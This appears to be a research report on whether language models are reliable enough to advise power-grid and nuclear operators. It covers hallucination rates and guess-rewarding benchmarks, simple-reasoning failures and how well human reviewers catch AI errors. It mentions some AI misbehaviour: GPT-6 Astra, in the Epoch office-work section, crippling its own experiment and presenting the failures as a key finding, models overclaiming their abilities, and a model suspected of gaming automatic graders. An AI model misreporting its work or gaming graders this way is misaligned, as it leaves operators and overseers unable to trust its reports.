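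Many facts about infrastructure resemble the obscure birthdays. The emergency rating of one power line, or the trip setting of one relay, may appear in a single document or only in documents that no AI developer has seen. A model's general knowledge of power systems narrows the range of plausible numbers but doesn't supply the right one, and a wrong number is harder to spot when it is plausible.

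Despite the theorem, a program could avoid hallucination entirely by answering only what it could find in a small database or work out with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem applies to models trained only to imitate text. Developers train models further before releasing them, and they could use that training to teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline a question when it lacks the answer.

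### Tests that reward guessing

Further training has reduced hallucination but not eliminated it. Kalai and colleagues think one reason is that developers want high scores on well-known tests, most of which reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will rank higher than one that has the same knowledge but abstains. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave partial credit.

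Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, gave the same explanation when it launched a test that penalizes guesses. It added that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. In a control room, a model can guess which breaker to open if a simulation will then test the guess. But if the model guesses a line's rating, the simulation will use that number as though it were correct.

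The explanation is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues argued for it without testing it directly. They examined how tests award points but didn't train models under different scoring rules to see which models guessed more.

### What a wrong answer should cost

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a sentence to each test question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points.

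If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose an operator asks for the load dump rating of the overloaded line near Philadelphia, and the model is 80 percent sure of a number. Under ordinary grading it should answer, because it can expect 0.8 points. With *t* at 0.9, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, and should say it doesn't know. If it were 95 percent sure, it could expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, and should answer.

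The penalty rises steeply as the threshold *t* approaches 1. It is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 99 points at 0.99.

Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the use. A utility, however, can estimate the harm for its own questions. A worker who gets the wrong manual from a search assistant loses a few minutes, so a threshold of 0.5 might be enough. Even 0.99 might be too low for a question about the rating of an overloaded line.

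Putting the threshold in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. DeepSeek-V3 answered the birthday question even though it was instructed to answer only if it knew, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would abstain at the right point.

They also want well-known tests to penalize wrong answers, because a few specialized hallucination tests won't change what developers aim for. That has begun to happen. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 5 percent of a model's score on the company's main index now depends on how rarely it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. But another 10 percent comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions that gives credit only for correct answers.

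### What the newest rates count

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the current version of the test that penalizes guesses. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and engineering, and models have to answer from memory, without searching. Another model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

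so it leaves out every question that the model got right. It measures how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one.

Leading models differ greatly in how often they state false things. The rate can also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
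| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% (calculated) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort come from a post the company published in late October.

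The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either answers wrongly or declines. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 percent therefore doesn't mean that 59 percent of its answers are false. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, answers 20 percent wrongly and declines the other 20 percent. Its hallucination rate is 50 percent, but only a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong.

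A very knowledgeable model can still have a high hallucination rate. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 percent of the test's questions right, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12 percent of all questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 57 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets the second most questions right, also has a high rate.

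A low rate can also mislead, because a model that declined every question would score 0 percent and be useless. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 percent, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

A model with a rate of 4 percent is wrong on at most 4 percent of the questions, whatever its accuracy. If such a model got 50 out of 100 questions right, it would get 2 wrong and decline 48. Fable 5.2 would give 29 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if one wrong answer does less harm than about three right answers do good.

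The test's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose for *t* = 0.5. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty would be nine points. Fable 5.2 would then score 79 − 12 × 9, or −29, which is worse than declining every question, and the cautious model would score 32. Fable 5.2 might answer fewer questions if the prompt included the larger penalty.

The differences in the table suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing if they choose to, but understanding the cause hasn't been enough. Three of the four researchers on the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, and a year later OpenAI's best model has the highest rate in the table.

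Carbon's rate is almost three times as high at high effort as at medium effort, possibly because longer reasoning produces more candidate answers, including wrong ones. A utility that tested Carbon at one setting and ran it at the other would be relying on the wrong figure.

Models have improved quickly on this kind of question. When the test first appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 later got 67 percent of that version's questions right and had a net score of 43, so it was wrong on about 24 percent. That is twice the share Fable 5.2 got wrong on the current version. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the current one leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

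Results for one model can also differ widely between tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then changed it to 2 percent about three hours later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, and said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. The two companies were clearly measuring different things, although both found that the newer model hallucinated less. The 51 percent comes from an older version of AA-Omniscience than the 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the higher figure isn't evidence that OpenAI's models have started to guess more.

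### Answers drawn from supplied documents

Few of the uses in grids and nuclear plants rely on a model's memory, since systems such as Genie and Neutron work from documents. A model is much less likely to get obscure facts wrong when it is given the right page, but it can still misread the page or add something that isn't there.

Surge AI's GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis also runs, tests this skill with 100 tasks that require models to combine evidence from long professional documents, including tables, charts and footnotes. The documents total 4,592 pages. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. In its September 9 results, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra passed on 31 percent of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27 percent. Five days earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had published slightly higher figures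 for both, along with 26.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

More than two thirds of GPT-6 Astra's answers failed, but some may have failed only because they left out something the experts wanted, not because they contained falsehoods. Small error rates also add up over 13 criteria. A model with a 91 percent chance of meeting each one would meet them all only about 29 percent of the time.

The test can also miss falsehoods. Artificial Analysis uses a model as the judge and gives it the answer and one criterion at a time, without the document. An answer that met every criterion but included an invented sentence on some other point would still pass. A legal test that the company runs is stricter because it gives no credit to any work containing a material hallucination, but its main score still combines omissions with inventions. A utility that wanted to know how often a model invents things while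 reading maintenance manuals would have to measure that separately.

Even an answer that matches its documents perfectly can be false. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that an earlier mathematical account of hallucination by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as any statement in the documents the model learns from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Power plants have the opposite problem. If a folder still contains last year's relay settings, a model that quotes them accurately gives the operator the wrong settings.

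### Grid data and factory networks

There is much less evidence about hallucination on infrastructure tasks. Alex Anderson's remark that language models sometimes invent categories of data is an expert's observation, not a measured rate. For example, if a database lists its circuit breakers under "Breaker" and a model writes a query for "LineBreaker", the database might return no results, and the model might then tell the operator that no breakers are open. This kind of error is one of the easiest to catch, because ordinary software can check every name in a query against the official list before the query runs.

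Colletto, Todaro and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for OT Network Configuration Analysis*, measured errors on a task closer to the ones that infrastructure companies might give a model. They built a system to check whether an industrial network follows good security practice. It works roughly as follows:

1. A search program finds relevant passages in security standards and guidelines.
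2. A language model turns them into a form about the network, with a reference to the practice behind each entry.
3. The user fills in the form.
4. The model judges whether each practice is satisfied or not satisfied, or whether there is too little information to tell.

The system used both of the usual protections against hallucination, retrieving documents and allowing the model to abstain. Its prompt included instructions to use only the supplied data and not to speculate. Even so, in results presented in August 2025, the model judged only 226 of 360 cases correctly, or about 63 percent. The cases were split evenly among six practices, including access control and software updates, and accuracy ranged from 60 to 66.67 percent by practice.

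The model repeatedly marked non-compliant answers as compliant. This is more dangerous than the opposite error, because a plant manager might leave a factory-set password in place, believing the system had checked it. Marking compliant answers as non-compliant would have wasted someone's time on an investigation, but it would not have made the network less secure.

The paper describes a system built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. But Colletto and colleagues ran the evaluation on Llama 3.2 with only 3 billion, and they suggest a more advanced model could do considerably better. They also wrote the test answers themselves instead of collecting them from real plants. The result is therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. It is more relevant to companies that choose a small model to keep sensitive data on their own computers.

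Before they used a language model as the judge, they tried the simpler method of comparing the user's answer with the recommended practice using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. It failed because sentences with opposite meanings often got similar numbers. "Remote access is disabled" can get almost the same numbers as "remote access is enabled". Genie and Neutron also use embeddings, but to find documents. The weakness matters less there because a passage that states the opposite is still about the right subject, though whoever reads it next must notice the difference.

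### What retrieval, citations and abstention leave unsolved

Retrieval is the most direct remedy for errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as a line's rating. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination but point out that the incentive to guess returns whenever the search finds nothing useful. A utility should therefore test its system both on questions its documents answer and on questions they don't.

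Looking things up doesn't help with errors of reasoning either. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question and has only one D. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

Sometimes a model misreads an ambiguous question. In an example from the same paper, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. The answer might be true, and a citation would make it look more trustworthy. An ambiguous abbreviation such as "COI" could cause the same mistake in a control room. The model would do better to ask what the operator means, but a test that awards points only for right answers gives no credit for asking.

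Citations make false statements easier to find if someone opens the source. They are most useful when they point to a specific clause or table, which an operator can compare with the answer in a few seconds. Hardly anyone will check a citation to an entire 400-page manual. A citation can also point to a real document that doesn't support the claim.

Abstention replaces a false answer with no answer, which is usually better if the operator can look up the fact elsewhere. It works only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. If a model gives a wrong rating with 99 percent confidence, even a strict confidence threshold will let the error through. Training can make a model's confidence less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from OpenAI showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training but less well after reinforcement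 learning.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests auditing a model by comparing its right and wrong answers at several confidence thresholds, below which it should decline to answer. A utility could do this with a few hundred questions about its own equipment, including some that nobody can answer from the documents. If raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removed mostly wrong answers, the model would be abstaining on the right questions. If it removed right and wrong answers in equal proportion, the model would only have become less helpful. Even when the model is right to abstain, an operator with 15 minutes to relieve an overloaded line has to spend some of that time finding the line's rating somewhere else.

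## Do models still fail at simple reasoning?

Even when given the right documents, a model can draw a foolish conclusion. Critics call this a lack of common sense, a term that covers several different failures. A model might miss an unstated physical fact, give different answers to the same question, or fail to notice that a situation is unusual. The best models have become much better at supplying unstated facts, but the evidence on consistency and on noticing unusual situations is less encouraging.

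### Alice's sisters and Beth's ice cubes

*Alice in Wonderland* (2024) found that the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did badly on questions like this one: "Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. The same models scored high on standard tests. Control questions with similar wording ruled out trouble reading the numbers or sentences as the cause of the failures.

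Those models predate the ones trained to reason at length before answering, so the result is weak evidence about a model a utility could buy today.

SimpleBench is a broader test, with more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. In one sample question, Beth drops ice cubes into a hot frying pan every minute, and the model must say how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, but the question contains enough numbers to make it look like an arithmetic problem.

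| Model or group | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable | 81.9% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra Pro and Fable 5.1 come from Tabbit, a website that reports model results, and the others come from SimpleBench. In about two years, the best score has risen from half the human score to slightly above it.

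The models' lead over people is too small to mean much. Tabbit explains that the nine people answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers in all, chance alone could easily move the human score by 3 points. The earlier human lead also means somewhat less than it appears to, because SimpleBench's designers wanted questions that people found fairly easy and the models of the day found hard, as the research group Epoch AI points out in its description of the test.

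### A thousand moves without a slip

In June 2025 a group at Apple published a more ambitious criticism. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

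Models that reasoned before answering did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also reasoned less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made little difference.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply that Alex Lawsen wrote with the help of a Claude model, argued that the set-up was unfair. The largest Hanoi puzzles required more text than the models could write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, yet the models got a zero for failing to solve them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle, several models wrote one.

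Small slips could also explain much of the collapse. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time, it will get through all 1,023 moves only about 36 percent of the time, and through 32,767 moves (15 disks) almost never. The score would drop sharply even if the model understood the puzzle equally well throughout. Small slips don't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles, so Apple's paper still has some value.

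Lawsen's point about programs matters more for a control room, because a model doesn't need to carry out a thousand steps itself if it can run software that does. The impossible river crossings are closer to a real worry, because an operator who asks for something that can't be done wants the adviser to say so. A test that only accepts a list of moves can't show whether the model would do that.

### Walking to the car wash

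In early 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. Many chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, skeptics took this as proof that AI isn't very intelligent.

Opper, which sells access to many AI models through one connection, tested the question more carefully. In Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 42 of the 53 models chose walking on the first try. They gave nearly identical reasons, namely that 50 meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

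The models probably had the relevant fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. According to the newsletter writer chorrocks in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the short distance pulls the models toward walking, because texts about short distances usually involve walking, while the purpose of the trip pulls them toward driving.

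An operator's question can contain the same kind of trap. "The breaker is already open, so is it safe to work on the line?" seems to be about the breaker, but an experienced engineer would ask whether the line is still connected at the other end.

Newer or larger models weren't always better. GPT-5 got the car-wash question right in seven of ten runs, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got it wrong every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right every time, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in only four of ten runs. Opper used each provider's default settings, which may have given some models little time to reason. In Opper's later poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still chose walking, including GPT-5.4 Mini.

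The question is now so well known that a model may have learned the answer from its training text, and a right answer from a late-2026 model would prove little. However, more varied experience agrees with the SimpleBench results. Mollick (2026), who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The model's score on AA-Omniscience makes the claim about hallucinations hard to accept, but Mollick is probably right about simple errors. The claim that language models lack common sense is out of date as a general statement about the leading models.

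Some utilities may run models that still fail at simple reasoning. All the Llama and Mistral models in Opper's test failed the car-wash question in every run. CAISO's Genie ran on models from those two families in 2025, though with extra training for its narrow task.

### The same question ten times

Opper also asked each model the car-wash question ten times. Of the 11 models that had been right the first time, only five were right in all ten runs. Perplexity's Sonar had passed the first test with a strange argument about the energy used to grow food. It failed all ten later runs, using the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion.

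Five models were always right, 33 were always wrong and 15 varied. Wunderlich considers the 15 that varied the most dangerous to use, because they can pass a test and then fail in deployment.

One remedy is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and its runs are independent, the majority of 11 runs will be right about 92 percent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same voting lowers its accuracy to about 25 percent. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model favors, so it helps only if someone knows that the model is usually right about that kind of question.

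Opper also put the question to 10,000 people, with two buttons and no context, and 71.5 percent chose driving. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person, but the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly, while GPT-5's is the share of correct runs. Most of those people would presumably give the same answer if asked again. A utility can train and test an operator and then rely on that person fairly well, but if a model is right seven times in ten, the utility can't tell in advance which runs will be correct.

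Most published scores don't show this difference. SimpleBench, for example, reports the average of five runs. A model that scores 87 percent might always get the same 87 percent of questions right, or it might get each question right about 87 percent of the time. In the first case, a utility could find the kinds of questions the model fails and avoid using it for them, but in the second, any answer could be wrong.

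Opper's test is also small. A model that fails a quarter of the time would still get all ten runs right in about one of every 18 such tests, so a perfect score doesn't establish that a model is reliable. And a single question about a car wash can't show how consistent models are when they read alarms.

### Proving theorems and failing at office work

The leading models can now do things that almost no person can. An OpenAI model has proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long and that physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the computer-checked version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

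Yet these models still can't do an ordinary office job to a professional standard. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, researching data centers and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

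Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. They stress that this doesn't mean the models did 65 percent of the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported similar results for six models, including two newer ones. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

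The result partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes the tasks that models can do, models will always fail at the ones that remain. The models also had to get everything right without feedback, which few managers would expect of a new employee.

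Models still do worse at office work than at mathematics, and much of the gap comes from what office tasks leave unstated. A mathematical problem normally includes everything the solver may assume, while office work depends on things that employees pick up by looking around. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model included so much information that readers would have struggled to find the point. Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple chart.

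On another test of office work, the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3 percent of the tasks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that only emerge from combining several sources. In one respect, the stronger models' failures are worse for a reviewer, who would throw away an unusable report but may approve a good-looking one that overlooks a conflict between an outage card and an operating procedure.

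A mathematician also tells the model exactly what to prove, while an employee often has to work out what the boss wants. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI commentator's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles with what its user wants it to do. Mowshowitz had thought developers had fixed this, and suspects the model is too good at pursuing whatever an automatic grader will reward. The review is mostly one writer's impressions and a selection of other people's. It also quotes a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored four times as high on alignment as the previous best model, partly because it asked for permission before acting.

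In a control room, misjudging the operator's goal could be worse than making an arithmetic error. An operator who asks how to get the line near Philadelphia below its limit also wants to avoid overloading neighboring lines and upsetting PECO, but might not type all that during an emergency.

The biggest difference may be whether a computer can check the work. When a model writes a proof in the language Lean, a computer can check each step immediately, and the model can try again if one fails. No program checks whether a research report has found the most important thing in the data, so the model has to judge that itself, and it judges its own work poorly. According to Hong, the models relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes another Epoch experiment,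 in which models trying to invent a new way of training AI achieved at most 15 percent of the improvement that a recent human method produced.

In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and limited the length of their responses so tightly that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

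An experienced researcher who saw a fifth of the results come back empty would suspect the equipment first, as would an experienced operator who saw a meter showing zero flow on a busy line. GPT-6 Astra is far better than most people at working out what follows from a set of measurements, but in this case it didn't check whether the measurements made sense. One case isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, but this kind of error matters most when a sensor breaks.

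### Reasoning about a power grid

Research on power systems has many examples of what can go wrong but few scores that a utility could use to compare models. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for a research institute of China Southern Power Grid, doesn't rank the models because the studies use different tasks, data and test cases. For example, GPT-4o calculated the wrong reactive power for three loads, while Argonne reported that GridMind got consistently correct results with several models. These results are hard to compare because the tasks were different and Argonne's system used conventional software to do the calculations.

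Meng and colleagues warn that a program written by a model can run perfectly and solve the wrong problem. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest way to supply 100 megawatts. One power station charges $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it can carry only 60 megawatts. Another, closer to the customers, charges $50. The correct plan takes 60 megawatts from the first and 40 from the second, and costs $3,200 an hour. If the agent leaves out the line's limit, the program will take all 100 megawatts from the cheap station and report a cost of $2,000 an hour.

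Leaving out a limit can never make the best plan more expensive, because every plan that was allowed before is still allowed. The mistake will therefore look like a saving or leave the cost unchanged. If it looks like a saving, an agent that judges its work by cost will prefer the wrong program to the right one.

A model can also run the wrong calculation for the question it was given. A power-flow program shows the voltages and flows once the grid has settled, but not whether the grid would settle after a sudden disturbance. That takes a separate study of how generators and controls respond. An agent could open a breaker in a power-flow simulation, find every flow within its limit, and conclude that the grid could withstand a lightning strike. Its arithmetic would be correct, but the results wouldn't support that conclusion.

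Such errors are harder to find when the model does many steps by itself. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLMs in control engineering, describes systems that search the literature, select papers, summarize them and draft a report without help. Meng and colleagues point out that if such a system checks only that it has finished the job, a bad assumption at an intermediate step can stay hidden. The system might use a rule from a standard written for another region or voltage level, and every later step would then be consistent with the wrong rule.

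### Ordinary days and emergencies

A model's general ability gives a utility choosing one some indication of how it will behave in a crisis. The models that do best on SimpleBench are also among the strongest at other work. GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which requires working out the rules and aim of unfamiliar games without instructions. A model that can do that is more likely to cope with a strange set of alarms than GPT-4 was.

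Models with similar general scores can differ a lot in practice. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one number. On tasks from Epoch's own work, Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent. The index doesn't reflect this gap on office tasks, so it is unlikely to show which model would do better in a blackout.

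An average taken from a utility's own records has a different problem, which is that rare events barely affect it. Suppose a control room has 10,000 alarms a year, ten of them unusual. Two models each handle 99.9 percent of the ordinary alarms correctly, but one gets nine of the unusual ones right and the other gets two. Their overall scores would be about 99.89 and 99.82 percent, and most managers would consider the models equally good.

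Emergencies also combine the conditions in which models have done badly. Sensors fail, so some readings are wrong. The operator types a short question that leaves out most of the context. Relieving one line may endanger another, and there may be no time for a second attempt. A model with a high average score is more likely to know the relevant engineering, but the score is weak evidence that it will notice a false reading or give the same advice twice.

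People have this problem too. An operator may work an entire career without seeing a regional blackout, and a good record on ordinary days doesn't guarantee good decisions during one. Utilities deal with this partly by putting operators through simulated emergencies. They could test a model the same way and, unlike with a person, repeat the same emergency a hundred times without the model remembering earlier attempts. If a utility included a broken meter in the exercise, it could count how often the model flagged the reading as suspect.

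## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Bainbridge and Green doubted that people could oversee machines well, but both wrote before professionals used language models at work. Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments in which people do a task with AI advice. Most measure how well the person and the AI perform together. Only a few count the errors the person catches, which is what a utility needs to know.

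### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

They measured these gaps with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large gain, and 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, a small loss.

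The average combines two opposite results. When people were better at the task than the AI, adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI's help. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with help, which was still below the AI's 73 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

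This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review as models improve. An operator who knows the local grid better than the model does is probably a useful reviewer. But companies will most want to use models for tasks that models do better than their staff.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, the two analyses agree even though they share almost no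 studies.

Neither average measures how many errors people catch, because a person can worsen a good AI system's results by rejecting its good advice as well as by accepting its bad advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76 percent on written cases with access to a language model and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access either rejected much of its good advice or never got it, perhaps because they wrote poor prompts.

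### Professionals given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that tested whether physicians catch a language model's errors. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

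Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those with flawed advice. Their top diagnosis was also right more often, at 90.5 percent compared with 76.1 percent. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop occurred even though some never looked at its advice.

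The scores combine cases with sound and flawed advice, which hides part of the flawed advice's effect. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, its top diagnosis was right only about 62 percent of the time on the other three. On that assumption, the physicians still resisted or ignored the bad advice more than half the time. Every participant had access to some AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none.

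*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output.

Experience helped radiologists catch errors in a study of 27 of them, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked after seeing a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

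| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A utility could recreate this experiment by accident. If it starts a model on easy cases and all the model's advice is good for the first few weeks, staff may learn to trust the model just before the hard cases arrive.

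*EduPanel* (2026) comes closest to measuring the share of AI errors that reviewers catch, which a utility would want to know. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were off by two points, 41 percent of those off by three and 55 percent of those off by four, so they missed almost half of even the largest errors. They also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when they recognized a problem. In a control room, an operator who doubts a bad recommendation but still approves it does not prevent the error.

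Some evidence suggests that professionals are more independent in real work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the notes didn't differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The doctors evidently weren't copying the model's assessments wholesale. But the notes may have been similar because the doctors thought for themselves or because they made little use of the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show how many of its errors they noticed.

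### Experiments in simulated control rooms

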